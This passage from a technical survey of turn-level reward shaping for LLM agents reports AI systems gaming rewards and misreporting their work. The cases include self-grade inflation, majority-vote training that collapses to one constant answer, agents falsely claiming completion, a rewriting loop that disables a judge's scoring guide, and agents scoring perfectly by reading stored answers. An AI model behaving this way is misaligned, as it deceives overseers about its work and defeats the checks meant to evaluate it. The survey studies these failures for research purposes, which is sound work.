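The theorem would not apply even if the differences were unclipped, because the learner never adds them up. It credits each turn with the result of the game and with that turn's own change in belief, but not with later changes. A question that mistakenly raises the belief keeps its credit when the next answer corrects the mistake, and a question that only sets up a better one gets no credit for the rise that the better one produces. Kim and Yun likewise credited each step of a proof separately, after finding that adding up later rewards made training unstable.

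The agent stays on the task because the reward for every turn includes the result of the game and gives belief a low weight. Training collapsed when that weight reached 0.5. This protection depends on tuning, so a weight that works for Twenty Questions might not work elsewhere.

Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), from 2025, applies the same idea to agents that search for information. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes IGPO's reward as the rise in the model's probability of the correct answer on each turn. Because the reward uses the probability instead of its logarithm, the differences can't add up to more than 1, and a move from 0.01 to 0.02 earns only 0.01 while a move from 0.4 to 0.8 earns 0.4. Early searches therefore earn little unless they make the answer fairly likely. The trainer again supplies the correct answer, and the model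 supplies its probability. If the reward counts falls as well as rises, the intermediate terms cancel, and the differences add up to the final probability (the terminal potential), which is not fixed, minus a fixed starting value.

### Counting the remaining candidates

ECHO moves the evaluation outside the model. Nath and colleagues tested it mainly on a game in which the agent must identify a secret number between 1 and 100 by asking, for example, whether it is even or lies in some range. A program tracks which numbers fit all the answers so far, and the main reward for a question is the fraction of those numbers that it rules out.

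A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 8.0% of games before training and 45.3% after training with ECHO. When trained instead with GRPO, which gave every turn the total reward of its run, it solved 14.7%. Both versions trained in the same game with the same rewards, so this is a cleaner test of turn-by-turn credit than the comparison in Twenty Questions. The ECHO model also asked fewer questions that eliminated nothing (18.6% of turns, compared with 39.2%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model that was not trained on the game, solved 43.1%. A reference player that could see the secret number while choosing questions solved 86.2%, so the ECHO model was still far from the best possible play.

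The fraction eliminated is not a difference of potentials, so the total reward depends on the route to the final list. A question that cuts the list from 100 numbers to 25 earns 0.75, while two questions that cut it first to 50 and then to 25 earn 0.5 each, or 1 in total. Rewarding the drop in the logarithm of the list's length would fix this, since both routes would earn log 4. For equally likely candidates, this drop is the information gain. The flaw probably does little harm in ECHO, which compares each turn's reward only with rewards for the same turn in parallel runs and doesn't add later rewards to it.

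The agent can't raise its score by becoming overconfident, because the program evaluates it against a target set by the game. It has to ask questions whose answers rule out possibilities. Nath and colleagues also trained a model to build a block structure from other agents' instructions, rewarding each change in how much of the structure was complete. These rewards do telescope to final progress minus initial progress, although ECHO again gives each turn only its own share. The simulator can calculate progress exactly in both settings, but Nath and colleagues name web search and medical diagnosis as tasks where it could not.

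### Progress without a correct answer

Self-Induced Outcome Potential (SIOP), a method by Hu and colleagues, trains a model that answers factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. SIOP treats the model's own final answers as possible targets, so it doesn't need to be given the correct answer. It also doesn't need an exact simulator.

For each question, the program samples four complete runs and groups their final answers by meaning. It uses a separate language model trained to judge whether one statement implies another, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. For example, "25 May 1965" and "May 25, 1965" form one group.

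Each group c gets a weight based on its share of the runs, m(c), and on the evidence for it, r(c). The evidence score is the average confidence, between 0 and 1, with which the separate model judges that the passages retrieved in that group's runs support the answer. The combined weight is

q(c) = m(c) exp(ηr(c)) / Σ m(c′) exp(ηr(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the groups and η, set to 1 in the experiments, controls the influence of the evidence. If three runs agree on an answer with an evidence score of 0.2 and the fourth has a different answer with a score of 0.6, the majority's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

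The program then returns to the start of each run and measures how strongly the model expected the answer that the run eventually gave. A frozen copy of the model supplies the average probability, p_t(c), of up to three wordings of that answer after turn t. The potential and the reward are

Φ_t = q(c) log p_t(c) and Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}.

In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the model has to find the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband, and the run's answer has a weight of 0.70. The average probability starts at 0.147. The first search returns her husband's name but also the biography of an unrelated chemist, and the probability falls to 0.019, for a reward of about −1.4. The second search finds the birth date, but the probability rises only to 0.025, for a reward of 0.2. When the model writes the answer, the probability rises to 0.810, for a reward of about 2.4.

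The first search was useful, although its own reward was negative. SIOP therefore adds all later rewards to each turn's credit, so the first search receives about 1.2 before the program adjusts for the group's average. The whole run also receives a reward equal to q(c) on its last turn, and the program gives this reward and the progress rewards half weight each.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. The table gives the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

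| Method | What it rewards | Needs correct answers | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | A correct final answer | Yes | 37.1 | 38.8 |
| IGPO | Growing probability of the correct answer | Yes | 36.9 | 40.1 |
| TTRL | Agreement with the majority answer | No | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| EMPO | The answer's share of the runs | No | 35.3 | 37.7 |
| SIOP | Growing support for the run's own answer, plus the answer's weight | No | 36.0 | 38.8 |

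SIOP had the best average of the three methods that work without correct answers, but its lead is small, and Hu and colleagues report only one figure per method, with no spread across repeated training runs. For the smaller model, SIOP's lead in exact matches comes from one test, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the training data included that test's training questions. Over the other six tests, EMPO averages 36.2% and SIOP 35.9%. SIOP still leads on those six under a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

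Removing parts of the method gives some evidence that turn-by-turn credit helps. The smaller model's average fell from 36.0% to 34.6% without the progress reward, and to 34.7% without the evidence scores. It fell to 35.1% when each run's progress rewards were added up and shared equally among its turns. However, the results for GRPO and IGPO show that turn-by-turn credit made no clear difference to the smaller model when correct answers were available.

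### Whether the potential is a potential

Hu and colleagues present SIOP as potential-based shaping and prove that its progress rewards telescope. Over a run of T turns, they add up to

q(c) [log p_T(c) − log p_0(c)].

The intermediate terms cancel because the program waits until all runs are over, then scores every turn with the same weight and target. But preserving optimal behaviour also requires that the agent be unable to influence the first and last terms, which do not cancel.

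In SIOP, the agent influences both the starting and final potentials. The final potential isn't zero, so the agent benefits from ending with strong support for its answer. The starting potential depends on c, the answer the run gives later, so two runs with the same question and model can start from different potentials. The starting term therefore no longer cancels when policies are compared.

The total therefore measures how much the model's support for its own answer grows from beginning to end, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose three runs give the same wrong answer and a fourth gives the right one, all with equal evidence, and the probability of each answer rises from 0.1 to 0.8. With the half weights, each wrong run earns a total of 1.15 and the right run earns 0.38, so training on these totals would make the wrong answer more common.

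Much of the final probability may also come from the act of answering. In the Jammeh example, the probability was 0.025 after the model had found the date and 0.810 after it had written the date down. The model gave a probability of nearly 1 to the exact wording it had just used. If writing an answer usually has this effect, p_T is high for every clearly stated answer and the total reward depends mostly on p_0, so the model receives more for answers that seemed unlikely at first. With a weight of 0.70 and a final probability of 0.81, the progress rewards add up to 1.2 for an answer that started at 0.147 and 3.1 for one that started at 0.01. The larger reward could be fair when the model has found something surprising, but the model would also receive it for a surprising mistake.

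The main check on confident mistakes is the weight q(c), which combines frequency and evidence. Hu and colleagues prove that a less common answer overtakes a more common one exactly when its evidence score is higher by more than

(1/η) log(m_common/m_rare).

They acknowledge that a large majority may be impossible to overturn. With their settings, this already happens when three runs out of four agree. The other answer's evidence score would have to be more than log 3 (about 1.10) higher, but scores can't differ by more than 1. Even if every passage fully supported the right answer and none supported the wrong one, the wrong answer would keep a weight of 0.52, and each wrong run in the earlier example would still receive 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the right run. When two runs agree and the other two each give a different answer, a lone answer needs an advantage of more than 0.69. That is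 also hard to reach, because the score is an average over all the turns of a run, and a decisive passage often appears in only one of them. If all four runs make the same mistake, there is no other answer for the evidence to support.

The agent can also influence the evidence by choosing what to search for, though it can't invent any, because the passages come from a fixed collection and a separate model judges them. A search that names a wrong candidate is likely to return passages about that candidate, some of which may appear to support it. SIOP takes its target from the agent's own runs and its evaluation from a copy of the agent, while an outside model weighs the evidence. The only condition for invariance that SIOP meets is that the intermediate terms cancel.

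### How the group average changes the total

SIOP makes one more adjustment that undoes part of the telescoping. Before adding up a run's rewards, the program subtracts the average reward per turn, μ, from every turn in the group, and divides by the standard deviation, σ. The credit for the first turn of a run with T turns is then

(total reward of the run − Tμ) / σ.

The total now depends on the number of turns. For example, suppose two runs each have a total reward of 1, but one lasts two turns and the other four. The average reward per turn is 2/6, or 0.33. Subtracting this from each turn's reward leaves the short run with a total of 0.33 and the long run with −0.33, so training encourages the first turn of the short run and discourages the first turn of the long one. If both totals were −1, the average would be negative and subtracting it would favour the long run instead.

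This has the same effect as adding a constant reward to every step of a task with an exit, which can change the best policy. When the average reward is positive, as in the Jammeh example, subtracting it penalises each additional turn. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the SIOP agent searched more at first and then settled at fewer searches than agents trained with the two other methods that need no correct answers. They interpret this as more efficient searching. The penalty per turn could also explain it, and the published results don't separate the two explanations. Subtracting the group's average total once from each run, instead of the average per turn from each turn, would remove the penalty.

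### Acting on what the evidence supports

The agents described so far earn reward for moving a belief towards an answer, but they also have to decide when the belief is strong enough to act on. Sin and colleagues found that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, often answer too early. Before each action, the models listed the answers they still considered possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and they listed several answers, untrained models still gave a final answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

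In their method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs*, the simulator is programmed with how each hidden answer would affect what the agent observes, so it can calculate the exact probability of every answer given the agent's observations. A teacher program looks ahead from these probabilities and favours either gathering more evidence or answering. The agent's reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would choose it, and the written line isn't rewarded.

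In the game with four cups, after the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3, lifting another cup earns about 0. Guessing cup 4 earns −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there, because the teacher would guess with a probability of only about 0.0006. Unlike a reward based on the correct answer, this one depends only on the evidence the agent has seen and not on its luck.

The invariance theorem doesn't apply because the reward is not a difference of potentials. The reward does resemble one based on a perfect potential, which lets an agent choose well by looking only at the immediate reward. The program also gives each turn only its own reward, because the teacher has already taken the future into account. Whether the resulting behaviour is optimal depends on the teacher, which had a success rate of 97.5% on the training games and 100% on a second set of visual puzzles.

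Sin and colleagues trained three models on one group of games and tested them on new games from that group, on the puzzles and on simulated kitchen tasks. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Training with GRPO and a reward only for correct answers lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on average. The new method also scored 9.3 points higher on average, though not in every combination, than a method in which a language model with access to the correct answer graded the agent's beliefs.

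After training, the agents rarely contradicted their own lists. When the evidence was insufficient and the list named several possibilities, they gave a final answer on at most 2.2% of turns. The improvement came from waiting for more evidence before answering. The lists were not consistently more accurate than before, and the agents' answers were no more accurate when based on the same amount of evidence.

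In another test with one of the models, Sin and colleagues rewarded the model for writing a list that matched the exact probabilities and gave no reward for the action. The model wrote a list before each action in every version. These are its success rates.

| Training | New games of the training type | Visual puzzles | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Reward for the list only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
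| Reward for the action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Reward for both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

An agent can learn to report its uncertainty correctly and still answer too soon. Rewarding the list alone didn't help on the training games and hurt performance on the other two tests, even though the program checked the list against exact probabilities. The comparison is slightly uneven because that version also lacked the rule that withheld encouragement from actions the teacher rejected, which depends on the teacher's view of the action. The result still fits the others.

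## Language models and agents that grade themselves

The confidence rewards described so far are computed from a model's probabilities. A language model can also grade its own work in writing, either with a number or by stating that the task is done. When this written grade sets the reward, the model can raise its reward just by giving itself a higher grade.

### A grade as the whole reward

Africa and Ting tested what happens when such a grade is the only reward. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary. Each run had 500 rounds and reused 100 examples. After each round, the program made the model's text more likely if the reward was above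 a running average.

In the control condition, the reward was the outside score and the model gave no grade. In a second condition, the model also graded its answer, but the reward was still the outside score. In a third, that grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same grading prompt, so any extra grade inflation in the third comes from the link between grade and reward.

Africa and Ting's lemma predicts grade inflation in the third condition, where always writing a grade of 1 earns more reward than grading honestly. On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its ROUGE score stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average outside score, was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade.

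The gap of 0.55 is hard to interpret. A good summary may share few words with the reference, so a model that grades it 0.75 isn't necessarily overconfident. The difference of 0.37 between the two conditions is better evidence. If the model whose grade was ignored scored about 0.20, as in the control condition, its average grade was about 0.75, compared with 0.97 for the model rewarded with its own grade. Higher grades would then account for 0.22 of the difference and worse summaries for 0.15.

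Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, and Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks. A ceiling effect may explain part of the difference, since a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grade by more than 0.2.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and did not lose the skill in training.

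Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two fairly small models and one simple form of manipulation. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grade even when training ignores it, to influence users or decisions about its deployment.

### From the level of a grade to its change

This experiment rewarded the level of a self-grade, not its change. But each round contained only one answer and one grade, so a progress reward would have had nearly the same effect if the model could freely choose its final rating. Suppose a frozen copy of the model rates the model's prospects at 0.5 before it answers, and the reward is the final grade minus 0.5. Every reward and the running average then fall by 0.5, so the model still learns to write 1. If the model also writes the opening rating, and training reinforces that text, it can learn to start at 0, which raises its largest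 possible gain from 0.5 to 1.

In longer tasks, a progress reward would not offer the lemma's reward of 1 on every step. Adding a task reward and fixing the terminal potential at zero would remove the benefit of a high final grade, as in the four-case analysis. Africa and Ting did not test that combination.

### Ratings written after the outcome is known

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, do use a progress reward with a free final rating. Their agent states how complete the task is at each step. When the episode ends, it reads the full record and the result, and rates every step again. The reward for step t is

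β(p_{t+1} − p_t),

where p_t is the later rating and β sets the weight. The last step earns no progress reward. Falls count as well as rises, so without discounting the rewards add up to β times the last rating minus the first. The program adds them to a reward for the outcome.

Inflation is less likely here than in Africa and Ting's experiment for two reasons. The agent already knows whether it succeeded when it writes the ratings, so a high final rating after a failure would contradict the record it has just read. Training also reinforces the text the agent wrote while acting, whereas Africa and Ting's program reinforced the grade itself. But the same network writes both that text and the ratings, so training could still change the ratings indirectly.

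Another part of the reward depends on whether the agent's ratings during the task agree with its later ones. An agent could earn it by reporting a steady rise from 0% to 100% both times, regardless of what happened during the task.

Before training anything, Ma and colleagues tested whether rating its progress helps an agent choose actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Asking for a rating before each action lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the agent mistook an available colour for a selected one and reported 80% completion.

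Showing the models example episodes with ratings written in hindsight raised success rates to 59.6% and 47.3%. The same examples with random ratings and invented reasons gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so the content of the ratings accounted for about two percentage points of the gain.

The full training method raised WebShop success by 5.8 to 11.6 points over baseline training for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. These gains can't be attributed to the progress reward alone, because the agents also learned from example reflections written by a larger model.

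### Self-judgment as a small penalty

*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives self-judgment a smaller role. The agent writes a plan, acts on it, and then reviews its record and flags steps that neither followed the plan nor helped with the task. Each flagged step loses 0.1 from a reward that otherwise depends mainly on the outcome, with a maximum of 1 for success. This penalty is not a difference of potentials. An agent that judges itself leniently can at most avoid the penalty, and the program does not reward the text of the judgment.

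Xue and colleagues varied the penalty's weight in experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the model's success rates in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

| Penalty per flagged step | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.0 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

The largest penalty reduced success in the shop to slightly below the level without self-judgment. The other results don't form a clear pattern. A penalty of 0.01 appears to help greatly in the shop but hurt in the household tasks, so some of these differences may come from variation between training runs.

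Xue and colleagues argue that the small weight keeps self-judgment from overriding the outcome reward. Their formula supports this only when outcomes differ. For steps taken under the same plan, the program subtracts the average reward from each step's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose every run under a plan fails, the agent flags one step in ten, and no other penalties apply. The flagged steps then receive a credit of −3 and the others +0.33, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1, so what the agent learns from those runs depends entirely on its own judgment.

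To check the accuracy of that judgment, Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.5, a much larger model, flag steps under the same instructions in 200 runs from the start of training and 200 from training step 50.

| Agreement with GPT-5.5 | Start | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps judged the same way | 72.6% | 90.1% |
| Agent's flags that GPT-5.5 shared (precision) | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5's flags that the agent shared (recall) | 74.1% | 89.2% |

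Among the steps that GPT-5.5 rated acceptable, the share that the agent wrongly flagged fell from about 30% at the start to 9% at step 50. Precision stayed flat, with about one flag in five still wrong by GPT-5.5's standard at step 50, because there were fewer bad steps to find. The figures imply that GPT-5.5 rated about 62% of steps bad at the start and 31% at step 50.

In a separate audit, GPT-5.5 checked 200 runs from each environment for agents that only appeared to follow their plans, without access to the agent's own flags. It classified 1.5% of the household runs and 3.0% of the shopping runs as suspected deception, but confirmed no cases.

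Both audits measure agreement with another language model, which may share the agent's mistakes, and Xue and colleagues report no human check of that model's labels. The main training runs lasted 150 steps, but the accuracy figures stop at step 50, so they would not show gaming that appeared later.

### Training towards the majority answer

A program can treat agreement among a model's answers as a sign of correctness instead of asking the model for a grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. An answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common final answer and 0 otherwise.

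Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote of its own attempts can help because the most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the vote selects the right answer and training makes it more common. But if 45% of attempts share the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states a proposition that, with a majority-vote reward, the model's probability for its initially most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

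On two of three training sets, Shafayat and colleagues' model matched the peak performance of a model trained on correct answers when both were tested on competition problems that neither had trained on. On DAPO, the third and harder set, it improved at a similar rate until about 400 to 600 training steps and then declined sharply. Its best performance there was about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on correct answers, which kept improving.

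The model's reward rose suddenly and its accuracy fell when it began writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for the reward, since identical answers always agree. This goes further than reinforcing a common wrong answer to one problem, because the model's answer no longer depends on the question.

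*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) documents the same failure in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. On two questions, one about preparing a sucrose solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model worked out the correct results in its reasoning (68.4 grams and τ₀/k) but gave 0 as its final answer. Because all its attempts gave the same answer, it received the full reward each time.

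Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks, which a small set of problems with known answers can identify. This is a practical remedy, but it brings back an outside check. Self-Induced Outcome Potential also starts from agreement among a model's answers, but weighs that agreement against retrieved evidence.

Whether majority votes can replace correct answers is still in dispute, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). It cites work in which training on majority votes collapses or loses a correct answer because the consensus is wrong. It also cites evidence that gains can come from spurious rewards or from test problems that were already in a model's training data. Either could explain part of the early improvement, so matching a model trained on correct answers for a few hundred steps doesn't show that the votes were a good substitute.

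### Progress reports from running agents

Agents also overstate their progress when no reward depends on what they report. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the state of the software. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signal completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. At that rate, an agent that failed one task in five would make a false claim on about 15% of all tasks. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89% within each set of tasks.

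Some agents read information from the apps, changed nothing and then reported that they had finished. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents checked little before stopping. Language model judges often accepted these claims because they treated a confident closing message as evidence.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied an agent that repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator, which the agent could not access, calculated the sign-ups from page size, text length, the number of registration steps and whether the page had a clear button. After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep it. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, each over three runs of six edits. The site started with 33.3 sign-ups on average.

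| Evaluator | Kept edits that did not help | Helpful edits rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed all 54 times that its edit was an improvement. This is not very surprising, since someone told to increase sign-ups will usually expect each edit to help, but it means the claims gave no information about which edits to keep. The simulator had a perfect record because its rule was to keep an edit only if sign-ups rose.

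In one run, the first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three added a customer quotation and similar features, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent logged all six edits as improvements. It had judged each edit separately instead of rating every version of the site on one scale, so its judgments didn't have to add up to the overall change.

The stronger model read the complete files and had instructions to reject edits without good evidence, but it had no way to check how the simulated users would respond. On another task, where the files showed the requirements, it kept no unhelpful edits, while half of the edits kept on the agent's own claims were still unhelpful. A better judge therefore helped most when it had access to the evidence of success.

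Park and Choi describe the study as a pilot with one agent model. They chose how strongly each feature affected sign-ups, so the 56% could change with a different simulator. The simulator also counted removing an email check as an improvement, although this might only have brought in unverified accounts.

The work began after a similar pattern appeared on a real consumer website, where an agent ran for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This is one uncontrolled case, and the agent's instructions counted new analysis as progress. The agents in these studies received no reward for favourable reports, so the results are evidence of unreliable evaluators, not of agents that learned to game them.

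### Rewriting prompts to please a judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) ran systems in which one language model rewrote the instructions for another, and a loop kept the versions that scored best. The tasks included contract review and assessing code quality, and a language model did much of the scoring. No model's parameters changed, but selecting instructions this way could still favour whatever raised the score.

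In one case, the loop learned to fill explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely. In another, the rewriting model replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The program could then no longer read the judge's replies and silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the average human score than the judge's earlier scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken version.

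Adding a second model to approve changes did not reliably prevent harmful ones. Wahi's system reversed six approved changes because they lowered measured performance. One of them had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Like the stronger model in Park and Choi's study, the approving model could read a proposed change but could not observe its effect.

Wahi recorded eleven types of failure but did not search for them systematically, so the list can't be used to estimate how often they occur. All the models came from one family, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and outsiders can't reproduce the work because the systems are private.

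Some agents scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test after finding stored answers on the computer, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. The perfect score exposed the problem by accident, because one faulty test case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation. Wahi now adds impossible cases on purpose and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate.
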